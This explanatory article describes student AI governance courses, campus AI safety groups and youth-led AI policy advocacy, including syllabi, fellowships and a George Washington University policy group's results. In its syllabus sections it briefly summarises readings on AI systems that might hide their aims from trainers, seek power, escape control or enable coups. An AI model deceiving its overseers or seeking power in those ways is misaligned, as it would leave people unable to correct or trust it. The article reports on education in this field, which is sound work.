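# Student AI governance tracks and youth-led AI policy advocacy

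## What are student AI governance tracks and youth AI policy groups?

A student AI governance track is the part of a university AI safety group's programme that covers law, policy and institutions. Students read about policy, discuss it and sometimes write about it. A youth AI policy group is an advocacy organisation, founded and led by young people, that works to change the law. The best-known example is Encode, which Sneha Revanur started in 2020 while she was at high school in California. Youth policy groups mostly focus on US state and federal law, although student groups also exist in Britain, Italy and Brazil.

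### Campus AI safety groups

A campus AI safety group is a student-run university organisation that teaches and supports work on the risks of advanced AI. The AI Safety Initiative at the Georgia Institute of Technology, which Gaurav Sett founded in 2022, is a large one. Georgia Tech reported in April 2026 that a ten-member student board runs the group with a few faculty advisers, and that more than 70 students take its introductory course each semester. The group also invites AI researchers to speak, and its members do their own research and have answered the US government's requests for comment on AI policy. SAFEAI at the University of Arizona has much the same stated purpose but is far smaller, with two officers and five members listed in the university's register of clubs.

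Chin and Rodskog (2026), in *Help us launch AI safety university groups*, counted AI safety groups at 37 of the top 100 US universities. They lead the AI Safety Seeding Initiative, which looks for students willing to start new groups. The figure is slightly uncertain because their list of universities without a group includes the University of Southern California, where students had once put together a full AI safety curriculum. Either that group had lapsed, which happens easily when organisers graduate, or Chin and Rodskog missed it.

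AI Safety USC's curriculum describes two halves of the field, technical safety and governance. It defines alignment, a central concern of technical safety research, as a system's ability to "act in accordance with human goals", and governance as how society manages the transition to a world with AI. If a model might help someone break into a power station's computers, a technical researcher designs a test of whether it can, or a way to train it to refuse. Someone working on governance asks who has to run the test, who sees the result, and what happens to a company that releases the model anyway. The two depend on each other, because a law requiring a test can't work if nobody can build one, and developers have little reason to act on a good test if they are allowed to ignore it.

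Technical and policy courses require different preparation. Harvard's AI Safety Student Team (AISST) runs both kinds. Its *Introductory Technical AI Safety Fellowship* is for people who already know the basics of machine learning, such as neural networks and how to train them. Its *Introductory AI Policy Fellowship* doesn't require that background. The policy fellowship covers questions such as how liability law could encourage developers to be careful, how effective US export controls on computing power have been, and how far the United States should cooperate with China on safety.

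A campus policy fellowship is a course of weekly readings and discussions that students run for other students, not a job or a degree course. AISST's lasts eight weeks, requires no work outside the meetings and includes dinner. Each participant joins a cohort, a small group that meets weekly with one facilitator. Student groups in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited time and money, also use "fellowship" in this way. Some of their organisers have wanted to drop the word because newcomers thought it meant something religious or felt that it oversold a reading group. Elsewhere, a fellowship is usually a paid post. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, pays fellows $18,000 and senior fellows $24,000 to work full-time for three months, according to its *AI Policy Fellowship Spring 2027*.

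### Frontier models, catastrophic risk and present harms

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. GPT-4 was one when OpenAI released it in March 2023, but it no longer is. "Most capable" is hard for a court to apply, so legislators have defined frontier models by the computing power used to train them. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the safety of such models, sets the threshold at 10²⁶ arithmetic operations.

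A catastrophic risk is the risk that AI causes mass casualties or very large damage, through misuse or loss of control. Misuse would include a terrorist getting expert help from a model to make a biological weapon. Loss of control would mean that a system acted against the wishes of its developers and users and they could not stop it. Under SB 53, the term covers incidents in which a frontier model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage.

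Present harms are those that AI systems already do to identifiable people, for example through biased risk scores and deepfakes. In 2020 Californians voted on Proposition 25, which would have replaced cash bail with an algorithm's estimate of the risk of releasing a defendant. According to TIME, Encode began with the campaign against it. Critics of such scores argue that a formula built on past arrests repeats any bias in those arrests, and a defendant whom it wrongly rates as high-risk stays in jail. Deepfakes are convincing fake images or recordings of real people, and a school pupil can make a pornographic one of a classmate with ordinary software.

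Catastrophic risks and present harms call for different laws. A statute on frontier models like SB 53 doesn't cover a bail formula or the many deepfake tools that are too small to qualify, and a ban on publishing deepfake pornography does nothing about biological weapons. The evidence also differs. Present harms have victims who can testify before a committee, while the case for acting on catastrophic risk has to rest on tests, smaller incidents and forecasts, since no such AI catastrophe has happened.

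Youth groups nonetheless campaign on both. In *Youth-led AI safety group demands protections for young users*, Gold (2026) reported that one group's top goals included preventing catastrophic risk, protecting people against digital fakes and leaving states free to pass their own laws. Encode's focus similarly shifted from a bail algorithm to the safety practices of the largest AI companies.

### Two kinds of organisation

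A campus group's output is trained people. Yixiong Hao, a co-director of the Georgia Tech group, told the university that he could do little himself in the next three to five years and could have more influence by persuading capable people to work on neglected problems. Georgia Tech's account emphasises where former members have gone, including the AI company Anthropic, the research organisation RAND and the UK AI Security Institute. Chin and Rodskog write that the strongest students can go from vague interest to a full-time job in six to twelve months. But a first-year student who takes a policy course has most of a degree left to finish, and any effect on policy is years away.

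Encode tries to change the law. Its list of recent wins consists largely of statutes and clauses in statutes, along with the defeat of a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. How much credit Encode deserves for these is a separate question. This work follows the legislative calendar. A California bill introduced in the winter has often become law or died by the autumn, so a campaign that is ready a month late may have to wait until the following year. Design It For Us, another youth-led coalition, released an AI policy platform ahead of 2024, according to The Up and Up's *Youth-led coalition of digital natives launches 'AI Policy Platform' ahead of 2024*.

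"Youth" describes the founders and leaders of such a group, not necessarily all of its staff. Revanur was 15 when she founded Encode, according to Qureshi, who interviewed her in 2026. By summer 2026, the organisation had ten named staff, seven of them in Washington, and its senior policy counsel had clerked for two federal judges.

These organisations also differ in legal form. A campus group is normally a registered student organisation, answerable to its university. Yale College's *Undergraduate Organizations*, for example, holds registered groups to the same undergraduate regulations as individual students. A group may also need somebody outside the university to hold its money. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative offers this service, known as fiscal sponsorship, to groups in Pathfinder, the nonprofit Kairos's programme of mentoring and grants for student organisers. Pathfinder's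 grants cover expenses ranging from computing time to pizza, but only graduate students can apply for a stipend for their time, so most undergraduates who run a group do it unpaid. Encode, by contrast, is a nonprofit with employees, and US tax law's distinction between education and lobbying directly affects its work.

| | Campus governance track | Youth advocacy group |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Prepare students for work on AI policy | Change the law on AI |
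| Legal form | Part of a registered student organisation; sometimes an outside charity holds the money | Independent nonprofit |
| Staff | Enrolled students, mostly unpaid | Young founders and leaders, in Encode's case with professional staff |
| Time horizon | Years | A legislative session |
| Measure of success | Where former participants go on to work | Bills passed, amended or stopped |

Real organisations fit these columns only roughly. Encode Justice, now called Encode, organised young people in chapters. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights organisation, put Encode Justice's membership at more than 1,000 high-school and college students. Georgia Tech's group, conversely, has gone well beyond what a reading group does by demonstrating the security weaknesses of language models on Capitol Hill.

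### How campuses divide the work

Some groups teach technical and policy topics in one course. AI Safety USC did so in discussion groups of five to ten people, and Georgia Tech does so in a six-week fellowship. MAIA's *Get Involved* describes an eight-week introductory reading group at MIT on why AI safety matters and what researchers and policymakers are doing about it. A single course needs fewer organisers and gives future lawyers some idea of engineers' concerns. However, according to the USC curriculum, people who know one field well may find the other less interesting.

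Larger groups tend to offer a separate policy course alongside their technical one. Harvard's AISST lets students take the two courses together. The University of Virginia's group, VAISI, invited applications for an AI safety fellowship and an AI policy fellowship in autumn 2026. In England, NAISI's *Nottingham's Student-Run AI Safety Group* lists one organiser for the technical stream and another for the governance stream. The syllabus in *Winter 2026 AI Governance Fellowship*, from Northwestern University's AI Safety & Governance student group, ranges from AI-assisted coups to copyright law, so a governance course need not be limited to catastrophic risk.

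At Yale, the division runs between clubs. In autumn 2025 Yale Daily News' *AI student groups grow amid debates spanning clubs and classrooms* described three of them with confusingly similar names:

- Yale Artificial Intelligence Alignment (YAIA), which students had founded the year before, concentrates on the long-term risks of AI. Its eight-week fellowship covers the core literature on safety and catastrophic risk. It admitted 25 students that autumn, out of a much larger number of applicants.
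- The Yale Artificial Intelligence Policy Initiative (YAIPI) dates from 2023 and deals with ethics and governance. Its six-week course in AI policy, the Turing Fellowship, took more than 40 students. It also holds regular brunches on subjects such as federal regulation, and it was trying out policy research groups.
- The Yale Artificial Intelligence Association (AIA) is for students who want to build things, through hackathons and joint projects. It had about 400 people on its mailing list and 100 active members. It had earlier shrunk to about five members, until new leaders reorganised it over a summer.

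Of the three clubs, only YAIA is strictly a campus AI safety group, and YAIPI runs the main policy course. YAIPI's president, Sydney Simpson, said the club meant to introduce students, especially those without a technical background, to debates about regulation and AI's effects on society. Yale students can therefore study AI policy without joining an organisation focused on catastrophic risk. At Harvard, the safety group runs the policy course, whose stated aim is to introduce students to the risks of advanced AI. Yale's arrangement probably reaches people whom a safety group would put off, but it may also mean that students of policy and students of catastrophic risk have less contact with each other. Simpson told the newspaper about a possible joint policy project with AIA, the club for builders, rather than with YAIA.

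### Timeline, 2020 to 2026

- July 2020: Sneha Revanur founds Encode.
- Spring 2022: students found the Harvard AI Safety Team, later AISST, by The Harvard Crimson's dating.
- 2023: students at Yale found YAIPI.
- September 2024: Governor Gavin Newsom vetoes SB 1047, a California bill on frontier models that Encode co-sponsored.
- July 2025: the US Senate removes a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill.
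- September 2025: Newsom signs SB 53, which requires frontier developers to disclose their safety measures.
- December 2025: Governor Kathy Hochul signs New York's RAISE Act, a second state law on frontier models.
- June 2026: a draft federal bill proposes three years of preemption, the overriding of state laws, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*.
- Summer 2026: Governor JB Pritzker signs Illinois's SB 315, which requires independent audits of frontier developers.
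- October 2026: Gold reports a youth-led group's demands for protections for young users of AI.

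## What does a campus AI policy fellowship teach, and how does it run?

Harvard's policy fellowship is a good example because several versions of its syllabus are public and other groups have copied from it. For spring 2026, AISST took applications until February 4. In earlier rounds it had more than 100 applicants and accepted about half. Past participants have come from Harvard College, from the university's law, business and public policy schools, and from PhD programmes at Harvard and MIT. AISST doesn't require previous work on technology policy, though it helps.

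### Recruitment and selection

Other organisations at the university do some of the advertising. The Harvard Law Artificial Intelligence Association's *Getting into AI law and policy* lists AISST's fellowships under "Start here", next to a guide to policy careers. Columbia's Center for Science and Society (2025) advertised the policy course of the Columbia AI Alignment Club (CAIAC) in *Job Opportunity*. AISST also announced its 2025 summer courses in *Summer AI Safety Intro Fellowships in Boston and Online*, a post on LessWrong, a forum where people have long discussed the dangers of AI. People who find the course on LessWrong have probably thought about catastrophic risk already, which may not be true of a law student who follows a careers page.

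Groups turn applicants away partly because they lack facilitators. Northwestern's AI Safety & Governance student group calls experienced facilitators "a real bottleneck". If AISST admits 50 people and puts six in each cohort, it needs eight or nine facilitators who each have two free hours a week. Harvard's organisers also think that selection improves discussions. In a guide to its technical fellowship, AISST (then called HAIST) wrote that it was selective to improve the experience of the people it accepted.

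AISST groups students into cohorts by schedule and, where possible, by similar background. A cohort of law students can skip a long explanation of negligence, but its members miss hearing from someone who trains models. AISST says only that its cohorts are small, while Oxford's have five to eight members and Georgia Tech's have six to eight.

### Facilitators

The facilitator is usually another student. AISST's facilitators for its summer 2025 courses were graduate students and older undergraduates with experience of AI safety research or AI policy. Columbia's are club members with academic or professional experience in the subject, according to CAIAC's *Policy Fellowship*. OAISI, the AI safety group at Oxford, pays its facilitators by the hour, and they arrange the meetings, answer questions on Slack and bring snacks and printed readings.

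Some facilitators also decide what their cohort reads. Barkett, who led one of Columbia's policy sections, wrote that each facilitator had tailored the curriculum to their own strengths. He ran his section as a graduate survey course and asked participants to propose research ideas by outlining an experiment, or by developing or attacking an argument in the week's readings.

Training for facilitators is short where it exists. The *Group Discussion Facilitator Training Guide*, written for student groups in effective altruism, is based on the view that the facilitator strongly affects how valuable a discussion is, and that people have to learn to facilitate well. Its organisers recorded videos of useful ways to steer a conversation and hoped that quick training would ease the shortage of facilitators. AI Safety, Ethics and Society, an online course, gives its facilitators a one-hour session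 the week before they start. An hour may be enough to learn how to draw out a quiet participant, but it won't prepare a third-year student to notice that the whole cohort has misread a statute.

### Reading in the meeting

AISST's in-person meetings last two hours and include lunch or dinner. Participants read during the meeting and pause to talk. The online version in summer 2025 instead had about an hour of reading before an hour-long call.

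Harvard's organisers first tried alternating silent reading with discussion on their technical course. *AGISF adaptation for in-person groups* reports that participants seemed more energetic with this format and rated the programme 8.6 out of 10 on average. There was no comparison group, so the rating can't show that the format was responsible. The post also credits good facilitators, smooth organisation, printed readings and a high bar for admission.

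Reading together solves a common problem in seminars, where many participants arrive without having done the reading. It also gives them less opportunity to have a chatbot do it. Cecil Abungu asks students in his AI safety governance classes not to start by having AI summarise the texts, and that request is easier to follow with a printed paper on the table.

The disadvantage is that the course can't cover much. Its eight two-hour meetings total 16 hours, including time spent eating. BlueDot's *Frontier AI Governance*, a free online course from a British nonprofit, takes about 40 hours, including four to five hours of readings and exercises in each of its six units. GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, runs a US policy programme with 12 two-hour sessions and three hours of preparation a week, or about 60 hours in total. Participants who want to list it on their CV must also write a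 memo or op-ed and pass an interview. Harvard's format is better for a student who wants to find out whether the subject is interesting, but it is only an introduction.

Other groups keep the basic format and change the details. Berkeley's student group, BASIS, adds a "week 0" meeting with no required reading. Nottingham's NAISI has a separate governance curriculum that takes much of its material from BlueDot. Northwestern advertises six weeks, but its published dates, from January 22 to February 12 or 19, allow only four or five meetings.

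| Group | Date | How it runs | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISST, Harvard | Spring 2026 | 8 weeks; two hours a week with a meal; no work outside meetings | Risks, liability, export controls, China, disclosure by developers |
| BASIS, Berkeley | Autumn 2025 | Weekly readings after an introductory "week 0" | AISST's older readings, with additions on AI safety and security |
| CAIAC, Columbia | Spring 2026 | 8 weeks; two hours a week with a meal; no work outside meetings | Risks, audits, controls built into chips |
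| Northwestern | Winter 2026 | 6 weeks advertised; 60 to 90 minutes a week with food | AI-assisted coups, warfare, copyright, US, Chinese and EU rules |
| NAISI, Nottingham | Spring 2026 | Governance stream with its own organiser and curriculum | Frontier AI governance, drawing on BlueDot's course |

Columbia's spring and autumn courses are open only to people at the university, because campus security keeps others out. Its summer course is online and open to students from elsewhere and working professionals.

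### The syllabus week by week

An older AISST syllabus lists how long each reading should take. Its newest readings are from 2023, so it was probably for spring 2024. It is still the best guide to what these courses teach, because much of it also appears at other universities.

**Week 1** introduces machine learning in 56½ minutes of reading and video. The mathematics channel 3Blue1Brown explains how a neural network recognises a handwritten digit. Each pixel's brightness enters the network as a number, and successive layers of simple units combine these numbers until the output for one digit is higher than the rest. In *The AI Triad* (2020), Ben Buchanan, then at a Georgetown University think tank, describes modern AI as computing power, algorithms and data. He argues that each gives governments different policy options, such as restricting chip exports or using visas to attract the researchers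 who write algorithms.

In *Visualizing the deep learning revolution* (2023), Richard Ngo compares the output of older and newer systems and argues that progress was unexpectedly fast and came largely from scaling up fairly simple methods. In a 2023 TIME article, Will Henshall uses four charts to argue that progress was unlikely to slow down soon, since all three parts of Buchanan's triad were still growing or improving.

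**Week 2** is about risk and takes 52 minutes. Dan Hendrycks and two colleagues at the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, divide catastrophic risks into malicious use, races between companies or countries, accidents in organisations, and AI systems that escape control. AISST assigns their passages on bioterrorism, persuasion, the concentration of power, and why a system might seek power. Alan Chan and colleagues argue that systems that pursue goals over a long period with little instruction may cause harms that are slow to appear and may gradually take decisions away from people. They also insist that a system's independence doesn't excuse the people who built it.

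The last reading that week is Ajeya Cotra's *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning* (2021). She compares humanity to an eight-year-old who has inherited a huge company and must hire an adult to run it. Some candidates want to help, some want only the child's approval, and some have plans of their own, but all of them can do well in the interview. Cotra argues that training rewards behaviour that looks good to the trainers, so good behaviour may not show which kind of candidate a model resembles. Her argument depends on whether training would produce models with hidden aims, and researchers disagree about that.

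**Week 3**, on safety standards and regulation, has the longest reading. In *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), Markus Anderljung and colleagues argue that frontier models are hard to regulate because dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, developers struggle to prevent misuse after release, and models spread quickly once someone publishes or steals them. They call for safety standards, a duty to register and report, and some means of enforcement. The paper's summary, posted on the event page of *Governing Intelligence* (2026), an online group for policy practitioners, mentions enforcement powers for supervisory authorities and a licensing system. It also proposes risk assessments before release and outside scrutiny of how models behave. Licensing, the most disputed of these ideas, would let a government stop a dangerous release, but large companies could handle the paperwork more easily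 than their small competitors.

The other reading is section 4 of President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. It required companies to tell the government when they trained very large models and to share the results of safety tests. California later used the order's provisional threshold for computing power in SB 53.

AISST allows 55 minutes for *Frontier AI Regulation* and 15 for the order. Participants have to read 30 pages of the paper at less than two minutes a page, with a break for discussion partway. In a two-hour meeting, this leaves 50 minutes for discussion if everyone arrives on time and can eat while reading. Six participants and a facilitator would have about seven minutes each. Someone who objects to licensing has time to say so and hear one or two replies, but hardly enough to work out an alternative. Brown University's group aims for an hour of reading and an hour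 of discussion (BAIST, 2025), and AISST's own week 2 would leave 68 minutes for discussion.

**Week 4** covers audits and evaluations. In *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023), Toby Shevlane and colleagues argue that developers should test whether a model could do something dangerous, such as carry out a cyberattack, and whether it would be inclined to. The results should influence whether a company continues training the model or releases it. AISST gives this paper 30 minutes, again with a break in the middle.

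**The later weeks** cover computer chips and specific policies. AISST's summer 2025 announcement mentions semiconductor policy, and its AISST course page from that year includes the question of how new hardware could keep malicious people from building powerful models. The usual argument for "compute governance", or regulating AI through computing power, is that chips are easier to control than software because they are physical objects that officials can count, and only a few companies can make the best ones. A government could use this control to find out who is training large models, decide who gets chips, or enforce a rule. Brown's autumn 2025 course had sessions on machine learning, risks and standards with almost the same titles as AISST's, followed by compute governance and regulation in the United States and abroad. The last session covered other proposals and careers.

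### How the curriculum spread

BASIS acknowledges that it took its curriculum from Harvard and added material. Its first week has the same four items as AISST's older syllabus and the same instruction to stop the neural network video after 12½ minutes. Its second week assigns the same odd selection of pages from Hendrycks, including the phrase "bottom of page 8". The Berkeley organisers replaced Cotra's essay with a more technical paper on alignment by Ngo and colleagues, and added an international scientific report on AI safety.

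In summer 2025, before the Berkeley course began, Harvard's AISST (2025) dropped Ngo's *Visualizing the deep learning revolution* and assigned only the summary of Buchanan's paper. BASIS still assigned both in full that autumn. Organisers who copy a syllabus have to check for newer versions themselves, and students with exams have little time to do so. Publicity seems to have become outdated in the same way. Columbia's page for spring 2026 describes its fellowship in nearly the same words as AISST's 2025 page, with the same four discussion questions, though AISST had by then rewritten most of its own page.

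Harvard's syllabus also has much in common with an earlier one from BlueDot. Reynolds (2023) lists the full contents of BlueDot's governance course in *AI Governance (Q3 2023 Cohort)*. Three of the four items in AISST's first week (the video, Buchanan and Ngo) were in BlueDot's first week. The papers by Anderljung and Shevlane, which open AISST's third and fourth weeks, were both in BlueDot's fourth. AISST's risk readings were different. BlueDot is therefore a likely source for part of the syllabus, although both organisations may have picked well-known papers independently.

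BlueDot, which ran its *AI Governance Course* under the name AI Safety Fundamentals, invited student societies on an older course page to run their own versions with its public curriculum and session plans. It had designed the course with experts at GovAI and the University of Cambridge. The course consisted of eight weeks of reading and discussion followed by a four-week project, and cost BlueDot about £600 per participant. A campus group that adapts the reading list may pay only for some dinners, but its version usually omits most of the original course's hours.

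Student groups have also reused BlueDot's technical material. TAISI's *Alignment Fellowship F25* describes the Toronto group's reading list as almost a copy of BlueDot's, and Georgia Tech's organisers write in *Lessons from a year of university AI safety field building* that they distilled their introductory course from BlueDot's material. The founder of George Washington University's AI policy group, which runs a writing fellowship, had taken BlueDot's governance course, according to *Reflections on building an AI policy student group*.

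### What changed by 2026

AISST changed the regulation week most, replacing both of its readings for summer 2025. Instead of *Frontier AI Regulation*, students read Jonas Schuett and colleagues, who argue that regulators should begin with broad principles and close supervision, and write detailed rules as they learn what works. A second new paper is about which powers US agencies already have over frontier models. In a third, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues call for stronger government oversight and much more spending on safety research.

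The newer syllabus also dropped the text of Biden's executive order, the only piece of federal AI policy on the older one, but added a 2023 explainer of it. President Trump had revoked the order in January 2025, about 15 months after it was signed, and Congress had passed no replacement. Students in summer 2025 were therefore reading about a measure no longer in force, which makes sense as history but not as an account of current law.

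AISST broadened its week on risk by replacing most of the Hendrycks reading with an international scientific report chaired by Bengio, while keeping the readings by Chan and Cotra. The assigned pages of the report cover malicious use, loss of control, the labour market, the gap between rich and poor countries in AI, and the danger of depending on a few companies.

AISST's list of questions had become more political by spring 2026. In 2025 AISST asked how regulators could audit frontier systems and what hardware could do. It now compares whole strategies, from a pause in AI development to American dominance or international cooperation, and asks whether early steps such as compulsory disclosure by developers would keep stronger regulation possible later. Liability, export controls and competition with China each have their own question. Audits no longer do, though AISST may still teach them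 within another week.

MAIA, the MIT group, also covers governance in its introductory course. The session, *Week 7*, begins with liability, or who pays when an AI system causes harm. A victim who sues for negligence generally has to prove that the developer was careless, which is difficult if nobody has settled what careful development looks like. Strict liability would make the developer pay without that proof, but it could discourage useful products. The session then covers chips and how well US export controls have worked against China.

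Northwestern departed further from the older model with a session on AI-assisted coups. A coup normally needs the cooperation of many people, including soldiers and officials who may refuse. The worry is that someone who controlled very capable AI systems could seize power without them.

Brown's course changed in both purpose and content between autumn 2025 and spring 2026. In autumn, the organisers wanted to equip participants "to begin a career in AI safety". For spring, BAIST (2026) promised knowledge that would help students develop a critical perspective and serve them in a career beyond Brown. The session titles no longer included separate sessions on machine learning and on risks, but now included one on the EU and China and another on the Middle East and North Africa.

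### Do the readings come from one circle?

A student could finish one of these courses having read mostly people who worry about catastrophic risk and often work together. The governance session of MAIA's *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026), a summer course at MIT, is a convenient place to check because its reading list is long and current. The list has 33 items: five core readings, 12 recommended and 16 for further study.

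| Publisher shown in the list | Readings |
|---|---|
| Carnegie Endowment for International Peace | 5 |
| RAND | 4 |
| Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Georgetown | 3 |
| GovAI | 3 |
| AI Frontiers | 3 |
| Lawfare | 2 |
| Six others, with one each | 6 |
| Author but no publisher shown | 7 |

Five publishers account for 18 of the 33 readings. The list names 22 individual authors, and four of them appear twice: Anderljung, Mia Hoffmann, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Gabriel Weil. Carnegie and RAND are old, large institutes, not AI safety groups. But some of the publishers are connected. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, which supports AI Frontiers, and he is also an author elsewhere on the list. Open Philanthropy, for years the largest funder of AI safety work, paid for the launch of CSET and has given money to GovAI and RAND. It has also supported student organisers,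 including those at Georgia Tech.

The objection is right about present harms. None of the 33 titles mentions deepfakes, biased risk scores or job losses, though Carnegie's survey of state AI law probably covers some of these. AISST's summer 2025 syllabus did somewhat better, with several pages on the labour market. But a student who wanted to work in a state legislature would have to learn about deepfakes and automated hiring elsewhere, even though bills on these would come up there at least as often as bills on frontier models.

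The readings cover a limited range of disagreement. MIT's core readings include *We're not Ready for AI Liability*, and *The Case for AI Liability* is among the recommended ones. Students also get a recap of the Trump administration's AI plan, though from a CSET analyst rather than a supporter of the plan. Judging by the titles, the debate is mostly about which rules would work best, and few of the readings come from people who think catastrophic risk is exaggerated or that new rules would do more harm than good.

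Harvard's own faculty offer an example of a wider selection in the Berkman Klein Center's course *Debates On Frontier Artificial Intelligence Governance*. It is built around three camps: accelerationists, who expect AI to improve life dramatically; "safetyists", who fear catastrophe; and sceptics, who doubt that AI will transform society and care more about existing problems such as bias. Its speakers include Dean Ball, who helped write Trump's AI plan, and Weil, whose work on liability is in MIT's list.

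Courses vary in how much they cover foreign law. Four titles in the MIT list are about policy in the EU or China, but none of these is a core reading, and no title covers the law of any other foreign country. BlueDot tells applicants that its current course draws heavily on American examples, alongside British, European and Chinese ones. BlueDot Impact's earlier audio readings, *AI Safety Fundamentals*, included a summary of the UNESCO recommendation on AI ethics, which all 193 member states had agreed to. Barkett offered his Columbia section national strategies from 18 countries and the African Union, but only as further reading. Brown's spring 2026 course gave the most attention to other countries, with whole meetings on regions outside the United States.

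Organisers choose the scope of their courses for different reasons. AISST's organisers tell applicants that they consider catastrophic risk from powerful AI one of the most important problems of our time, and BlueDot tells people looking for a course on corporate compliance that its course isn't one. Northwestern's organisers wanted a more topical course, so they took most of their material from recent legislation and current political debates.

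Time also limits the reading, since a group that promises no homework can assign only about an hour a week. AI Safety USC therefore preferred short readings. It also wanted participants to form their own views on the risks instead of deferring to others, which is hard for someone who has read only one side. Lack of time doesn't explain why a reading list leaves out the sceptics.

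## What do students do beyond the readings, and what has it achieved?

Some campus groups also have students write policy memos, answer government consultations, meet officials, visit agencies, role-play crises and organise conferences. The most detailed public record of this work is of the AI Policy Accelerator, which a student at George Washington University started in spring 2026, his last semester. He wrote down his targets at the start and later published the results, including some that disappointed him.

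### The AI Policy Accelerator at George Washington University

The university has about 27,000 students and a campus three blocks from the White House. Many of its graduates go into government, but it had no student group devoted to AI. The founder thought the government needed more people who understood AI and that his fellow students could be among them. He was much less sure that this would reduce the dangers of AI, because a government career can take a decade to build and he suspected that superintelligence, or AI far more capable than people, was only two or three years away.

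He avoided much of the paperwork of starting a new club by setting up the group inside the university's chapter of the Alexander Hamilton Society, which prepares students for careers in foreign policy. The chapter already had official status, a newsletter and a network of interested students. Kairos's Pathfinder programme provided most of the funding, which went towards food, transport and AI subscriptions. Total costs for the semester were in the low thousands of dollars.

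Time was the larger burden. The founder spent about 15 hours a week on the group, more than on any of his courses, and over 25 in the busiest weeks. Five other organisers spent about five hours each, bringing the usual total to roughly 40 hours a week. Recruiting took a month, so the main programme didn't begin until late February, about a third of the way through the semester.

The group had two tracks. Anyone could come to the general events, which included an introduction to AI policy, a session on a dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War, and three evenings with outside speakers. Two of those evenings were about careers, with speakers from the Horizon Institute for Public Service and TechCongress, which both help people with technical skills find work in government. At the other, Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, lectured for half an hour on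 who should govern AI and then took questions for 40 minutes. Students had to do little at these events beyond attending, and they mostly got advice and contacts.

The site visit was harder to arrange, and the founder hadn't expected to get one at all. A friend of a friend worked at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that houses the government's centre for AI standards and testing, and helped the group get a three-hour tour. The tour included a laboratory that uses AI in materials science. The students also spent 45 minutes with one of the main authors of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a guide to handling the risks of AI systems, and could ask the author directly how it came about. The visit didn't lead to any written work.

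### The writing fellowship

The second track was for committed students. Each writing fellow was to write a think-tank-quality policy memo, a short document that describes a problem and recommends what a decision-maker should do about it. Fellows agreed to attend eight weekly 90-minute workshops and to research and write between sessions. The founder lectured in the first weeks, and after that fellows were supposed to bring drafts and comment on each other's work.

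Twelve students signed up and five finished. A sixth planned to complete her memo over the summer. Fellows often missed workshops or arrived without having done the work, which left the others little to comment on. Most put off writing, several rushed at the end, and the founder thought some memos were below their authors' ability.

The group published the memos on its Substack, and the fellows presented them at a closing ceremony. Of the two memos the founder considered best, one argued that San Francisco should reverse its ban on using AI to set rents, and the other proposed using language models to reduce forecasting failures in US intelligence. He doesn't mention any official who read either. The group could easily have sent the rent memo to San Francisco's city government, its obvious audience.

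Most of the memos were about subjects other than catastrophic risk, such as regulating deepfakes and mental-health chatbots or using AI for short-term economic growth. The founder, who worries about human extinction, found these subjects mostly irrelevant and said he would give superintelligence much more time if he ran the group again. But he had deliberately opened the group to people who didn't share his fears, and they freely chose the kind of subject that MIT's governance reading list leaves out.

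Carnegie Mellon's AI safety group, the Carnegie AI Safety Initiative, also chose near-term subjects for its *Pittsburgh AI Policy Hackathon*, a writing contest announced for April 2026. The prompts covered consumer fraud, the power of large AI companies, and privacy and copyright. Students from any university in the area, working alone or in pairs, had nine days to write a brief of under 1,500 words. The best entrants would present their briefs to judges for a share of at least $4,000. This format gives students a guaranteed reader and a deadline too close to put off, both of which the Washington fellowship lacked, but nine days leaves a beginner little time to learn the subject.

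The George Washington founder was also unhappy with how little his members learned about the technology. He thought most couldn't have defined a token (a piece of text, often part of a word, that a language model processes as a unit) or explained the difference between the computing power used to train a model and the power used to run it. Anyone who wants to argue for a different threshold in SB 53 needs to understand that difference to know what a figure for training computing power leaves out. He described himself as more of a policy person and didn't know how to fix the problem, except perhaps by inviting computer scientists to run some of the events.

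He concluded that a reading group would have been more productive, with informal help for anyone who still wanted to write a memo. In Harvard's format, participants do the reading during the meeting, which would have removed one of his main difficulties.

### Targets and results

| Measure | Target | Result | Founder's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active members | At least 20 | About 50 came to at least one event; about a dozen came regularly | Partial success |
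| Major events | At least 4 | 5 | Success |
| Members who found technology policy or think-tank roles | At least 4 | 3, with 3 more waiting to hear | Probable success |
| Members who published research papers | At least 5 | 5 | Success |

Some of these verdicts are generous. A dozen regulars is well short of 20 active members, and if the dozen includes the six organisers, the group had only about six other regulars. The five research papers appear to be the five memos, which did not need an outside editor's approval. The five events took place, but one was a conference organised jointly by students from several universities.

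Members who answered the exit survey rated the experience 8.7 out of 10 on average, with 8.3 for how much they had learned about AI policy and 7.1 for how much the group had helped their careers. Those who would still be on campus the next semester rated how involved they expected to be at 4.3 out of 5. The learning score is hard to reconcile with the founder's view that most members couldn't explain basic terms. Both could be right, since the survey asked about policy, but people are also poor judges of how much they have learned about a subject that is new to them.

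### Conferences

Thirty-five students from East Coast universities, five of them from George Washington University, attended the conference in Washington, D.C., from April 9 to 12, 2026. They heard from staff of RAND and three smaller think tanks, took part in workshops and ate informal meals with the guests. The purpose was to help them enter AI policy work in the capital.

Eight students from around the country organised the event in under three months, after many of them had met at a Pathfinder retreat in January. The George Washington founder had argued against a spring date because he didn't think they could be ready in time. Most participants and guests said afterwards that it had been worthwhile. It produced contacts, but it would take a year or two to find out whether those led to jobs.

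Students outside AI safety groups also hold conferences on AI governance. Duke Cyber directed a one-day undergraduate conference on governance and AI in February 2026, with speakers from the White House and AI companies. At Harvard Kennedy School, the AI & Tech Policy Caucus organised an AI policy symposium because its members saw growing interest among current and incoming students. An AI safety group planning a public conference may therefore find that other students already run one, whereas a four-day meeting for 35 people gives each attendee far more time with the guests.

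The Georgia Tech group aimed at a wider public with its *Spring AI Safety Forum*, an afternoon event in March 2025 for researchers, students, people in industry and anyone else who was curious. After a keynote, attendees could choose between a technical workshop and one on governance. The organisers called it the largest AI safety event in Atlanta and were pleased that it reached people other than undergraduates.

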